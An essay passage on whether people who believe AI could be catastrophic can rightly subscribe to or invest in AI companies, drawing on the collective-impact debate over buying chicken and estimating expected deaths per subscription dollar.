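# Buying from and investing in a technology one believes to be catastrophically dangerous

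## The question and the terms it needs

The ethics of buying from and investing in a dangerous technology concerns people who think a technology could cause a catastrophe but still pay for its products, recommend them to others, or own shares in the companies that build it. Philosophers and economists developed most of the arguments for older cases, mainly factory-farmed meat, fossil fuels and weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now the main case, because some people who fear it are also its customers and shareholders.

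Critics argue that keeping money out of an industry makes it a little less profitable, and that a less profitable industry grows more slowly and is easier to regulate. They conclude that anyone who thinks an industry does more harm than good should keep their money out of it, unless its products bring them some large benefit. Opponents of fossil fuels largely accept this reasoning. They press universities and pension funds to sell their shares in fuel companies (divestment), and would find it strange for a campaigner to advertise coal. Yet some of the people who give the direst warnings about AI subscribe to it, show off what it can do and invest their savings in it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes the related charge that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to the AI companies. Members of this movement try to do as much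 good as possible with their money and time, and have long worried about AI.

The comparison with fossil fuels is imperfect. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* points out that environmentalists do not share the fuel companies' belief in fossil fuels as the route to abundant energy. Some want less economic activity, while others want plenty of energy from renewable or nuclear sources. Many people who fear AI, however, share the AI companies' hopes. They want the medicines and the growth but object to the chance of disaster, and they have no alternative comparable to solar power. The puzzle remains, since a person can want what a technology offers and still refuse to pay for it until it is safe, but the difference helps explain why a worried AI user might not feel much like an environmentalist who burns coal.

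Polls give only a rough idea of how many people are in this position. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans using AI more while thinking worse of it. According to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*, 55% of the 1,397 adults in that poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and only 27% had never used it. At least about 28% of the sample must therefore have used AI and expected net harm from it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports similar use in another university survey, in which 72% of adults had tried a major AI tool and 27% used AI daily. But expecting harm in daily life is a much weaker belief than expecting catastrophe. On catastrophe, Alexander's essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey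 by Grace and colleagues, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Presumably most of those researchers use AI too.

### Four questions in one

The question is when it is rational, and when it is wrong, for a person to contribute to a technology that they believe has a real chance of causing a catastrophe. A contribution is the money, use or publicity that a technology gets when someone buys it, invests in it or promotes it.

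The question is about people who believe the technology is catastrophically dangerous, whether or not they are right. Someone who buys AI thinking it harmless faces no puzzle, even if AI later proves lethal. *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a post in which a ChatGPT subscriber explains cancelling after a series of safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, makes the same distinction. It describes sending OpenAI money as possibly the worst thing many of its readers regularly do, but does not extend that criticism to everyone else: "Normal people don't have assumptions that would make them care."

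People who argue about such cases tend to treat four questions as one, though the answers can easily differ: whether the act adds to the danger, whether it is wrong, whether the person is to blame for it, and whether it fits what the person claims to believe.

Whether an act adds to the danger is a question of cause and effect, separate from whether the act is wrong. A subscription might add to the danger and still be the right choice if the subscriber uses the product to find flaws in AI systems and that work removes more risk than the fee creates. An act might also be wrong without adding to the danger. If a company has more willing investors than it needs, another will take the place of any who refuses. Replaceability means that someone else would have done the same thing. Many people feel that a replaceable investor who does invest still shares responsibility for what the company does.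 Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity, and they disagree about whether a person can be complicit through an act that changes nothing.

Blame also depends on what the person knew and what choices they had. A worker whose pension scheme buys AI shares without asking them may be contributing to something terrible but deserve no blame. The same goes, at least in part, for a programmer who thinks AI will probably end in disaster but would lose their job by refusing to use it.

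People can act consistently with their beliefs and still be mistaken or cause harm. A man who says that AI will probably kill everyone, and that his twenty dollars a month makes no difference to whether it does, has not contradicted himself, though he may be wrong about the economic effect of his twenty dollars. An enthusiast who expects only good from AI and invests everything in it is also consistent, but if the pessimists are right, he is helping to bring about a disaster.

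*How should one feel morally about using chatbots* is a discussion opened by someone who thinks their own use makes almost no difference but still feels a strong disdain for chatbots. They ask whether the disdain is warranted, leaving aside how best to manage it. It probably isn't if only effects matter, but it might be if there are other grounds for refusing to use chatbots.

### The acts

"Supporting AI" covers at least six acts, and they reach the companies by different routes.

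Free use is by far the most common kind. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers in late February 2026, according to the magazine Dazed, so about one user in eighteen paid. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT at OpenAI, thinks the number of subscribers could quadruple but will always be a minority of users, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Free users use computing power, but they also give the company data and a larger audience to show investors. It isn't clear whether OpenAI gains or loses more from them. *Cancelling GPT subscription* tells readers to give up the free version as well, because their data might be worth more to OpenAI than the fee. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* wonders whether quitting the free tier would instead save OpenAI money, though it might also reduce investors' confidence. For people who keep using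 ChatGPT, a reply in *How can I use AI without increasing AI risk* suggests switching off the chat history or telling the company not to use their data, which should keep their conversations out of the training material.

Paid use adds revenue and evidence that people will pay. Public promotion may involve hardly any money. It has an effect when other people try the product because someone they trust has praised it or, for example, run a contest for fiction written with it.

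"Investing" can mean buying existing shares or funding a company directly. Existing shares are bought on the secondary market, where investors trade among themselves, so the money goes to the previous owner. Direct funding happens on the primary market, where the company receives the money in exchange for new shares or a loan and can spend it on chips. An index fund, which holds shares in every company on some list, mostly trades on the secondary market. A fund that follows the S&P 500, the standard list of large American companies, holds Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia whatever its investors think of AI, so many people own part of the industry without having decided to.

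With any of these acts, it also matters who receives the contribution. The subscriber who left OpenAI in 2024 moved to Claude, made by Anthropic, a company they trusted more, and said they would drop it too if it fell short on safety. A buyer like this still contributes to the technology but hopes to make it less dangerous by shifting business from one developer to another. That hope could be misplaced, but switching for this reason differs from buying whichever product is best.

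### Measuring a small contribution

The expected harm of an act is the harm it might do multiplied by the probability that it does that harm. An act with a 1% chance of killing a hundred people has an expected harm of one death. For a purchase, the relevant probability is the amount by which the purchase raises the chance of harm. A person may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still reasonably think that their subscription changes that figure by far less than a billionth.

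Nobody can measure such a movement directly, so arguments about it usually start from the total. Imagine a product with a million subscribers, whose custom together raises by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would kill a thousand people. The total expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths. The average effect of a subscription is that total divided by the number of subscriptions, which comes to 0.00001 deaths. The marginal effect is the extra harm from one *more* subscription, and it need not be the same number. Dividing the marginal effect by the average effect gives the marginal ratio, *m*, so that

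expected harm of one more contribution = *m* × (total expected harm ÷ number of contributions).

If the danger grows in proportion to the number of subscribers, *m* is 1. If the company would build the same thing with or without the newcomer, *m* is 0. It can be greater than 1, for example when each contribution attracts others.

Much of the argument about AI subscriptions is a disagreement over *m*, though the people arguing rarely put it that way. One reply to *Cancelling GPT subscription* says that a subscriber increases OpenAI's real and perceived ability to make money by one part in the number of subscribers, or one fifty-millionth if there are 50 million. This gives each customer an equal share of the company's commercial promise, which amounts to assuming an *m* of about 1. A reply in *How should one feel morally about using chatbots* argues that the big AI companies are not short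 of funds, and that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars it would sell another billion dollars of stock. On this view, twenty dollars a month might raise the price of that stock very slightly, leaving existing owners with a slightly larger share of the company, but it would have no real effect on what OpenAI can build. That makes *m* close to 0. Even with the same figure for the total danger, the two estimates of what one subscription does could differ by a factor of millions.

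The second reply is a version of the inefficacy objection, the claim that one person's purchase is too small to affect production, so its effects cannot make it wrong. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes a wider "problem of collective impact", which arises whenever enough people could avoid or reduce a serious harm by choosing one way, yet no single choice seems to make a difference. Its main example comes from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. One more pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, a single drop, which is too little for him to feel. So the marginal effect of a pint on anyone's suffering seems to be zero, while the average effect is as much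 relief as one man gets from drinking a whole pint.

Nefsky also adopts a distinction between the underlying quantity that people add to (water in the cart, carbon dioxide in the air) and the morally important thing that depends on it (thirst, the harm from a changing climate). A subscription plainly adds to OpenAI's revenue, but it may not add to the danger, and "it makes no difference" is a claim about the danger. Someone can dispute that claim by giving an instrumental reason to refuse, one that shows how refusing could help avert the harm. They can also give a non-instrumental reason without disputing the claim, such as what the purchase expresses or which group it makes the buyer part of.

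The word "threshold" has two unrelated meanings in these debates. A trigger point is a level of sales at which a producer changes how much it makes. For example, a shop that orders chickens in crates of 25 orders one crate fewer only when sales have dropped by 25 birds. A justificatory threshold is the smallest benefit that would make a contribution permissible. If a subscription does a dollar's worth of expected harm to other people, then on a lenient view anyone who gains more than a dollar may subscribe, while on a strict view the gain might have to be ten dollars. A trigger point is a fact about a business, but where the justificatory threshold lies is an ethical question that sales data can't answer.

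### Chicken, coal and weapons

Most of the arguments come from three older cases. The first is buying factory-farmed chicken. The harm is close to certain and comes one bird at a time, but it is uncertain whether a shop or farm responds to a single sale. The second is burning coal or owning a coal mine. Each tonne burned adds carbon dioxide to the air, and the damage builds up gradually over decades and across the whole world. The third is deciding whether to take a job in weapons research. The scientist would contribute labour, another candidate will probably take the post if they turn it down, and the harm depends on what a government later does with the weapon.

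A technology that might cause a catastrophe differs from all of these in two ways that matter to the arguments. First, the harm is uncertain. People can visit a farm to see what happens to chickens, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, and the expected harm of a contribution depends on the probability the buyer assigns. Second, the product on sale may be harmless in itself. The same writer who thinks OpenAI doesn't need anyone's twenty dollars names two ways in which using a technology could be bad: the use itself might set off the catastrophe, or it might bring in resources for building a later version that could. The writer thought that using the ChatGPT of the time posed no danger of setting off a catastrophe. On that view, the worry is about what today's revenue will fund, which puts more steps between the purchase and the harm than there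 are when someone buys chicken.

The harm, if it came, would also come all at once. Burning less coal reduces warming for everyone, however small the cut. Halving the money that goes into AI might prevent a catastrophe, delay it by some years, or have no effect, and there would be no smaller catastrophe beforehand to learn from. A single contribution can change only the probability of the event or its date.

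The harm would also fall on the buyer, but self-interest alone is not enough to make buyers careful. Suppose a purchase raises the chance of everyone's death by one in a trillion. No sensible person would give up a useful tool to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk to themselves, so a purely selfish buyer would go ahead. Yet across eight billion people, the same purchase has an expected harm of 0.008 deaths, which is a lot to weigh against a month of better email.

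## Does one purchase change what gets produced?

That calculation assumes one purchase changes the risk. The inefficacy objection is that it usually doesn't. For chicken, the question is how many extra birds farms raise when a shopper buys one more.

The objection starts from assumptions that its opponents share. A factory-farmed chicken suffers more than anyone gains by eating it, and buying chicken is wrong because of its effects only if a purchase makes things worse on average. The bird on the shelf is already dead, so buying it can hurt chickens only by leading farms to raise more of them. But a shop, a wholesaler and a processor stand between the shopper and the farm, and each orders in bulk and expects some waste, so one sale is too small to change anyone's order. The purchase therefore does chickens no harm, the shopper gains a meal, and on balance the effects favour buying. Budolfson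 (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, defends this reasoning and points out that it is awkward for utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on welfare. The views about suffering that led the utilitarian Peter Singer to condemn eating chicken would end up supporting it.

The scale of the industry makes the claim about farms plausible. The American meat company Tyson produced an average of 40.9 million chickens a week in its 2013 financial year, and Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, doubts that the company would adjust its production for one, two or twenty missing sales. She doesn't think giving up chicken for life helps either. Someone who would have eaten four chickens a month for sixty years buys 2,880 fewer, but a company that reviews its sales monthly would find only four missing each time.

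### The expected-effect reply

Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan accept that most purchases change nothing, but they argue that a few change a great deal and that shoppers can't tell which ones will.

Norcross gave a version with numbers in 2004, which Budolfson quotes. Imagine 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year. Suppose the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. Someone who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that change, so the expected number of birds spared is

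(1 ÷ 10,000) × 250,000 = 25 a year,

which is what that person used to eat. Norcross admitted that 10,000 was a guess but thought the true figure unimportant. If it took 50,000 people to get a response, the chance would be a fifth as large and the change five times as big.

The example of a butcher's shop that orders chickens in crates of 25 comes from Kagan (2011). It is tempting to say that every 25th customer causes a new order and the other 24 do nothing, but Kagan shows that this isn't quite right. If the shop sells 67 birds in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two after selling 66. So nobody made a difference that day, not even the person who bought the fiftieth bird. If the shop sells exactly 75, any one of the 75 customers could have prevented a crate by staying away. What matters is whether the day's total is a multiple of 25, and a customer with no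 special information should put the chance of that at 1 in 25. The butcher wants neither empty shelves nor rotting stock, so if it takes *T* sales to prompt an order, the order will be for about *T* birds. The expected effect is therefore

(1 ÷ *T*) × *T* = 1 extra chicken for each chicken bought,

whatever *T* is. On this argument the marginal effect equals the average effect, and the marginal ratio *m* is 1.

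Kagan allows an exception for shoppers who know their purchase won't trigger an order. Suppose a shopper has proof that an order goes out after every 25th chicken sold and that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. Buying a 67th then has an expected effect of zero, and someone who judges acts only by their results can't object to it. Kagan thinks shoppers almost never know this much. Most of the later debate is over whether he is right about this.

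Some harms and benefits build up in amounts too small to notice, like the relief from a single drop of water in Parfit's desert. Kagan thinks these cases have trigger points too. Suppose a torture machine has a thousand switches, each adding too little current for the victim to feel. The victim says he isn't in pain when every switch is off and says he is when every switch is on. If no single switch changed his answer, he would still say he wasn't in pain after the thousandth. So at least one switch must affect how he feels, and anyone who flips a switch might be flipping that one.

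### Richard's shirts

Budolfson thinks it is a mistake to infer "my chance is 1 in *T*" from "I don't know how many others will buy". In his counterexample, Richard prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. They cost so little to make and earn so much that he doesn't care about waste. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour for almost nothing as stove fuel. He will print 25,000 only if he sold more than 18,000 the month before.

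There is a real trigger point here, and passing it adds 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, though, there would have to be a 1 in 5,000 chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month. Richard's sales record makes the chance far smaller. As a rough illustration, suppose his monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is

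5,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000006 shirts.

A curve with fatter tails would give a bigger marginal effect, but still far below 1. Richard would presumably stop printing if nobody bought his shirts, so 15,000 sales keep 20,000 shirts in production. The average effect is therefore about 1.3 shirts per sale, some twenty million times the marginal effect.

So Kagan's formula can't be true of every market with trigger points. The chance that a purchase sets off a change in production depends on how far expected sales are from the nearest trigger point, and a buyer may know something about that distance.

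Budolfson thinks we are often in the same position as Richard's customers. When someone turns off the lights at home, for example, he says the change is too small for the power company to measure and is lost among the insignificant digits when the company adds up its meter readings. But rounding creates trigger points too, which weakens the example. A company that rounds to the nearest thousand units will miss a one-unit change 999 times in a thousand and record a change of a thousand the other time.

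### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson argues that the chicken industry works much like Richard's basement. Some meat expires in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and becomes dog food or animal feed, just as Richard's spare shirts end up in the stove. The slack at each stage may be small, but he thinks it is reliable enough to make the chance of one purchase affecting the farm "nearly infinitesimal". He adds that even if a tiny change in price did reach producers, it would hardly affect how much they produce. Cattle ranchers, for example, tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow and take whatever profit results.

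Nefsky doubts both numbers in Kagan's formula. A company that sells *T* fewer chickens than it expected doesn't have to produce *T* fewer. It could advertise, look for new buyers or move into new markets, and cut production only a little. The chance of reaching a trigger point also isn't 1 in *T*. If Tyson cut production only after a 5% fall in sales, the trigger point in 2013 would have been a shortfall of about 8 million chickens. Sales rarely miss a forecast by that much, so the chance of a shortfall of exactly that size is far below 1 in 8 million. An executive at a large agricultural company told Nefsky that it had lost about 5% of the market to the gluten-free trend and hadn't cut wheat production in response.

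That anecdote is weak evidence about wheat production as a whole, because one company's output can hold steady while its competitors' output shrinks. If it were typical, even a 5% fall in demand would not reduce production, and large groups of buyers would be as powerless as individuals, which is a stronger conclusion than Nefsky needs.

In *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, Chignell (2020) imagines a fast-food chain that combines Richard's habits with Kagan's crates. Its regional branch orders a million chickens a month, enough for 20 million sandwiches. If customers buy between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, the chain throws out or donates the surplus and repeats its order. If they buy fewer than 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer chickens the next month, and it makes a similar cut for every further 100,000 unsold sandwiches. By Kagan's reasoning, each sandwich has a 1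 in 100,000 chance of changing the order by 5,000 chickens, so its expected effect is a twentieth of a chicken, the same amount as the sandwich contains. But demand has stayed between 19.9 and 20 million every month for ten years. A customer can be fairly sure that it will do so again, so Chignell concludes that the expected effect is far less than a twentieth of a chicken.

McMullen and Halteman reply in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018) that a shopper can infer almost nothing from slack about how close the next order is. Sometimes slack is stock that a firm runs down before reordering, like a warehouse of eggs that it refills when nearly empty, which is a larger version of Kagan's crate. Sometimes it is waste that would cost too much to eliminate, and buying one more chicken doesn't change how much of it there is. Profit margins in farming and food retail are also thin, so firms have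 good reason to keep both kinds of slack small.

They agree that most farms produce as much as they can, but a farm at full capacity can still close. When prices fall, most farmers absorb the loss, while those barely surviving switch to something else or sell their land. Many chicken growers are heavily in debt and have only short contracts, so the companies they supply can respond quickly by dropping a grower or delaying the next delivery of chicks. An average grower raises 329,000 birds a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest possible adjustment is to delay one grower's delivery by a day, a shopper has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of changing production by 900 birds.

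McMullen and Halteman get the 1 in 900 figure by assuming that sales and production keep pace over time, so it gives a sense of scale but isn't independent evidence of a one-for-one effect. They think competition makes this assumption likely to hold in the long run, but they acknowledge that the long-run supply response is hard to measure and that no accurate studies of it exist for the chicken industry.

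They also argue that sales carry over. An unsold chicken stays in stock and can delay the shop's next order, or the one after, whereas a vote for a candidate who was going to win anyway has no further effect. Budolfson had anticipated this in his shirt case, where the shirts are made of paper so thin that unsold ones fall apart after a month. Fresh chicken doesn't keep for long either, so how much carries over depends on how quickly shops reorder. McMullen and Halteman say that modern checkouts track each sale and reorder automatically.

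In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden adds that slack moves trigger points further apart but doesn't remove them. A purchase is then less likely to reach one, but the resulting change is usually bigger if it does. To conclude that a purchase is safe, a shopper would need to know both how the slack works and roughly how much everyone else will buy. Budolfson assumes that Richard's customers know these facts. Hedden thinks not even industry experts could work them out for chicken, especially over several years, when lower profits leave farmers with less to invest and discourage newcomers.

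Chignell's answer is that shoppers don't need to know where the trigger points are, as long as they know that the chance of being at one is extremely small. But that isn't enough. Norcross's 1 in 10,000 is small too, and it was enough for an expected effect of 25 birds. What matters is whether the chance is small compared with the size of the change. Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, thinks people go wrong here because they treat very small chances as if they were zero. He recalls a physicist who reassured television viewers that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider destroying the Earth was no more than about one in ten million. With seven billion people alive, that would have been an expected 700 deaths. (Norcross was later told that the physicist's figure was much too high.)

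Norcross also asks how small the effect would have to be before it stopped mattering. A broiler chicken lives for about six weeks, so if each purchase added only a twentieth of a chicken, the diner would still have to weigh the pleasure of the meal against about two days of a bird's suffering. Hedden suggests that even a hundredth of a chicken might be enough to make the purchase wrong, so defending the purchase would require showing that its effect is very close to zero.

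### From a million chickens to one

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) start with the effect of buying a very large number of extra chickens, which economists can estimate. They then argue that the effect of buying one chicken is seldom very different from the average effect per chicken of the large purchase.

The starting figure comes from a 2011 book by F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who estimated that production rises by about 0.76 chickens for each extra chicken people want to buy. The figure is below 1 because extra demand pushes up the price, which leads some other shoppers to buy less. So if Americans across the country wanted to buy a million more chickens in an ordinary week, farms would raise about 760,000 more. A million is only about half a percent of weekly consumption, so the estimate doesn't depend on a sudden rush emptying the shelves.

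The number of birds is an approximation, because farms can also meet demand with heavier birds. Between 1997 and 2017 the American population grew by 19% and the average American's chicken consumption by 28%, but the number of broiler eggs hatched rose by only about 16%. Breeders might well have made chickens heavier anyway, so this doesn't refute the 0.76 figure, but it is a reason not to treat it as accurate to two decimal places.

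To get from a million purchases to one, Isaacs and colleagues first use an argument from parity. The effects of the million purchases add up to 760,000 birds, an average of 0.76 each. If the first purchase added only a thousandth of a bird, some of the others would have to add more than the average to make up for it. So a purchase can have a tiny effect only if it is unusual. Write *E*₁ for the expected effect of one purchase and *E*ₙ for that of *n* purchases. If the first purchase has at least a fraction *c* of the effect of each later one, then

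*E*₁ ≥ *c* × (*E*ₙ ÷ *n*).

If the first purchase is at least half as effective as any of the others, for example, it adds at least 0.38 birds.

A defender of the sandwich-chain case will say the first purchase is unusual because sales are currently far from any trigger point and later purchases bring them closer. Isaacs and colleagues reply that a million extra chickens across the country would mean fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand a week. For the defender to be right, either three more sales in one shop would have to transform the effect of the next sale there, or sales in Arizona would have to transform the effect of a sale in New Jersey. They think both unlikely. An employee who knows her shop's ordering rules might have good reason to think a purchase there is especially unlikely to matter, but this can't be true of every purchase.

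This argument is persuasive about shops, but less so about companies further up the supply chain. If shops in Arizona and New Jersey buy from the same processor, sales in one state affect how close the processor is to its next change in production plans. Isaacs and colleagues accept that the real market is neither a million independent shops nor one giant factory, but they think it is closer to the shops.

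Their argument from uncertainty doesn't need parity. Suppose that production responds to sales in a very jagged way, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. The shopper still doesn't know where on that curve the country is. Let *F*(*x*) be the number of chickens farms raise when people buy *x*, and suppose for simplicity that any total between 9 and 10 billion is equally likely. The expected effect of one more purchase is then the average of a billion one-chicken steps, and the steps add up to the whole difference between the two ends:

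*E*₁ = [*F*(10 billion) − *F*(9 billion)] ÷ 1 billion.

The jumps and flat stretches drop out, and the effect of one purchase equals the large-scale average.

Real uncertainty isn't that even, so Isaacs and colleagues prove a more general result. They measure how concentrated a shopper's beliefs are with a number they call tightness, *t*. For a bell curve, this is the probability that total sales fall within the most likely stretch of *n* chickens. Then

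*E*₁ ≥ (*E*ₙ ÷ *n*) − *b* × *t*,

where *b* is the most that any *n* further purchases could add to production, per purchase. Suppose a shopper expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens this year and is 95% sure that the true total is within 20 million of that. The most likely stretch of a million chickens then has a probability of about 4%. With *b* set at 2, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens. Isaacs and colleagues say not to take this number literally, but it doesn't depend heavily on their choice of *b*. If *b* were 10, the minimum would still be 0.36. A less certain shopper would have a *higher* minimum.

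They also answer the objection that more of the signal from a purchase is lost at each stage of the supply chain. Suppose only one in ten orders from shops reaches wholesalers, and only one in ten orders from wholesalers reaches producers. Each purchase then has a hundredth of the effect it would otherwise have, whether it is made alone or as one of a million. So if large groups of purchases do change production, the chance that the signal from any one of them gets through can't be close to zero.

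### What the buyer would have to know

Isaacs and colleagues calculated that even at Chignell's sandwich chain, buying twenty sandwiches, which contain one chicken's worth of meat, has an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens. If a chicken's suffering is more than about twelve times as bad as twenty sandwiches are good, the sandwiches are still not worth buying.

They leave out the details, but a rough calculation shows how the figure can be so high. Ten years is only 120 months. If there were a 0.6% chance each month of sales falling outside the usual range, the chain would still have about an even chance of ten years without a change. Suppose that sales follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, and that the chain changes its order by 5,000 birds at either end. The chance of landing exactly on a given trigger point is then about 1 in 2 million, and the expected effect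 is

2 × 5,000 × (1 ÷ 2,000,000) × 20 = 0.1 chickens per twenty sandwiches.

A decade of steady sales sounds like overwhelming evidence, but it reduces the effect by only a factor of ten or so.

Isaacs and colleagues grant that a longer record would reduce the effect further. But the chain changes its order only if the month's sandwiches use fewer than 995,000 chickens or more than a million, so to get the effect below 0.001, a customer would have to be more than 99% sure that the number will be between 996,000 and 999,000. Nobody knows national chicken sales that precisely, relative to the size of the changes that affect production. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) adds that sales are harder to predict when campaigners are urging people to change their habits. Someone considering giving up chicken for moral reasons has some reason to suspect that others are too.

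The uncertainty argument has a more serious limit, which Isaacs and colleagues mention only in a footnote. They assume that the amount people buy is independent of where the trigger points are. Hedden describes how this could fail if Richard deliberately sets his trigger points well away from the sales he expects. A customer might then have no idea whether he sells fifteen thousand shirts or fifteen million and still know that one more sale is very unlikely to matter. Hedden doubts that chicken works this way, because many producers compete and none controls the total. That is less reassuring about an industry in which a few companies plan their capacity around expected demand, and AI may fit that description better than poultry does.

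The size of the effect matters even to people who don't judge acts only by their results. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, argue that reasons based on virtue, fairness or self-expression should also be stronger when the expected benefit is greater. Otherwise those reasons can't explain why people should put more effort into organising a union than into arguing with strangers online.

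Kagan was wrong, then, to think that *m* must be close to 1 wherever producers try to match supply to demand. The value of *m* depends on how production responds to large changes in sales and on what the buyer knows, and both have to be established by evidence. For chicken, where the average effect is about one bird raised per bird bought, the evidence puts *m* at roughly 0.7. That figure can't be applied directly to AI subscriptions, which aren't ordered by the crate and which add to a company's revenue without using up stock. But a subscriber who knows only that AI companies make very large plans, and not what would change them, isn't justified in assuming that *m* is zero.

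## What one buyer's contribution might cost in expected lives

Even a very small marginal ratio could matter if the harm it multiplies is large enough. A critic of AI promotion tried to put a number on that harm in an online argument about a contest for AI-written fiction. The critic gave AI about a 1 in 8 chance of killing everyone, which comes to a billion expected deaths with 8 billion people alive. Total investment in AI was then just under $2 trillion, by the critic's reckoning. Sharing the deaths evenly among the dollars gives

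$2 trillion ÷ 1 billion expected deaths = $2,000 per expected death.

On these figures, paying an AI company $2,000 does about as much expected harm as killing a stranger. The critic thought this estimate of the harm was, if anything, too low, because a dollar spent now should advance AI more than a dollar spent later would.

### From dollars to deaths

The estimate assumes that every dollar does the same harm. Putting *m* back in allows for the possibility that one more dollar does less than the average dollar:

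expected deaths = *p* × *N* × (*d* ÷ *D*) × *m*,

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *N* the number of people it would kill, *d* what the buyer spends and *D* what everyone spends. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, so the critic's figures give

(1 ÷ 8) × 8 billion × ($240 ÷ $2 trillion) × *m* = 0.12 × *m* deaths a year.

If *m* is 1, eight years of subscribing causes about one expected death. Suppose a life is worth $10 million, and the subscriber gets $1,000 a year from the product beyond what it costs. The yearly harm at *m* = 1 is then worth $1.2 million, and the subscription breaks even when *m* is

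$1,000 ÷ $1,200,000 ≈ 0.0008.

So a subscriber who accepts these figures should keep paying only if each dollar they spend does less than about 1/1,200 as much harm as the average dollar.

These numbers only illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured *p*, and *N* counts only people now alive. Including people who would never be born would make the break-even value much lower. The formula also leaves out whatever good AI might do for people other than the buyer. Someone who expects AI to save more lives than it ends would subtract the lives saved, and might conclude that each subscription does good on balance. The calculation is for people who think the danger outweighs the benefits.

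Total spending is the easiest input to update. It has to cover the same period as the probability. If 1 in 8 is the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone, then *D* should include both past spending and all future spending until that happens. OpenAI told its shareholders that it had agreed to buy about $665 billion of computing from cloud companies by 2030, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026, in Chinese). Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to its amended stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Together, these commitments come to about $1.56 trillion. Adding them to the critic's $2 trillion probably counts some money twice, because part of the commitments will pay for data centres that other companies have already built.

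| Total spending (*D*) | Dollars per expected death | Deaths a year from a $240 subscription, if *m* = 1 | Break-even *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.56 trillion (the two companies' commitments alone) | $1,560 | 0.15 | 0.0007 |
| $2 trillion (the critic's figure) | $2,000 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| $3.56 trillion (both added together) | $3,560 | 0.07 | 0.0015 |
| $10 trillion (if spending keeps growing) | $10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0042 |

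Across the whole table the answer moves by a factor of about six. That is small beside the disagreement over *m*.

The harm also grows with the size of the bill, and some bills are very large. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, counts about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. They averaged about $2.2 million, roughly what 9,000 subscribers would spend in a year at $20 a month. The roughly 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230 each. An employee who chooses a large firm's AI supplier therefore controls far more money than they could withhold by cancelling their own account.

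### What is left of the fee

Part of each $20 monthly fee pays for answering the subscriber's own questions. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mainly on running its models. That left 39 cents of each dollar, or $7.80 of the fee, towards everything else, including $8.6 billion of research and development.

If only development adds to the danger, the cost of serving customers has to come out of both *d* and *D*. Multiplying the death toll by 0.39 corrects only *d*. Research and development made up 57% of OpenAI's operating costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. If the rest of the industry spends in similar proportions, the death toll should instead be multiplied by 0.39 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.68, which lowers it from 0.12 deaths a year to 0.08.

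Individual subscribers can differ greatly from the average. They pay a flat fee, so someone who uses the product all day may cost the company more than $20 a month. Their subscription would then take money away from development, leaving aside the data and publicity they provide. New customers may also be less profitable than existing ones. Anthropic said in its filing that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its long contracts, and gave this as the main reason for its third-quarter operating loss.

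Anthropic's own margin is harder to work out. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter against revenue of $17.0 billion, but that spending covers training new models as well as serving customers. The computing needed to serve customers therefore cost at most 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic also pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company hasn't disclosed how much it pays them.

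Still, none of this brings an ordinary subscriber close to breaking even. The margin alone would do that only if the company kept less than a tenth of a cent of each dollar.

### Would the company spend any less?

A better defence of the subscriber is that the leading companies aren't short of funds, so they would replace a missing fee by selling a little more stock rather than cut the training budget.

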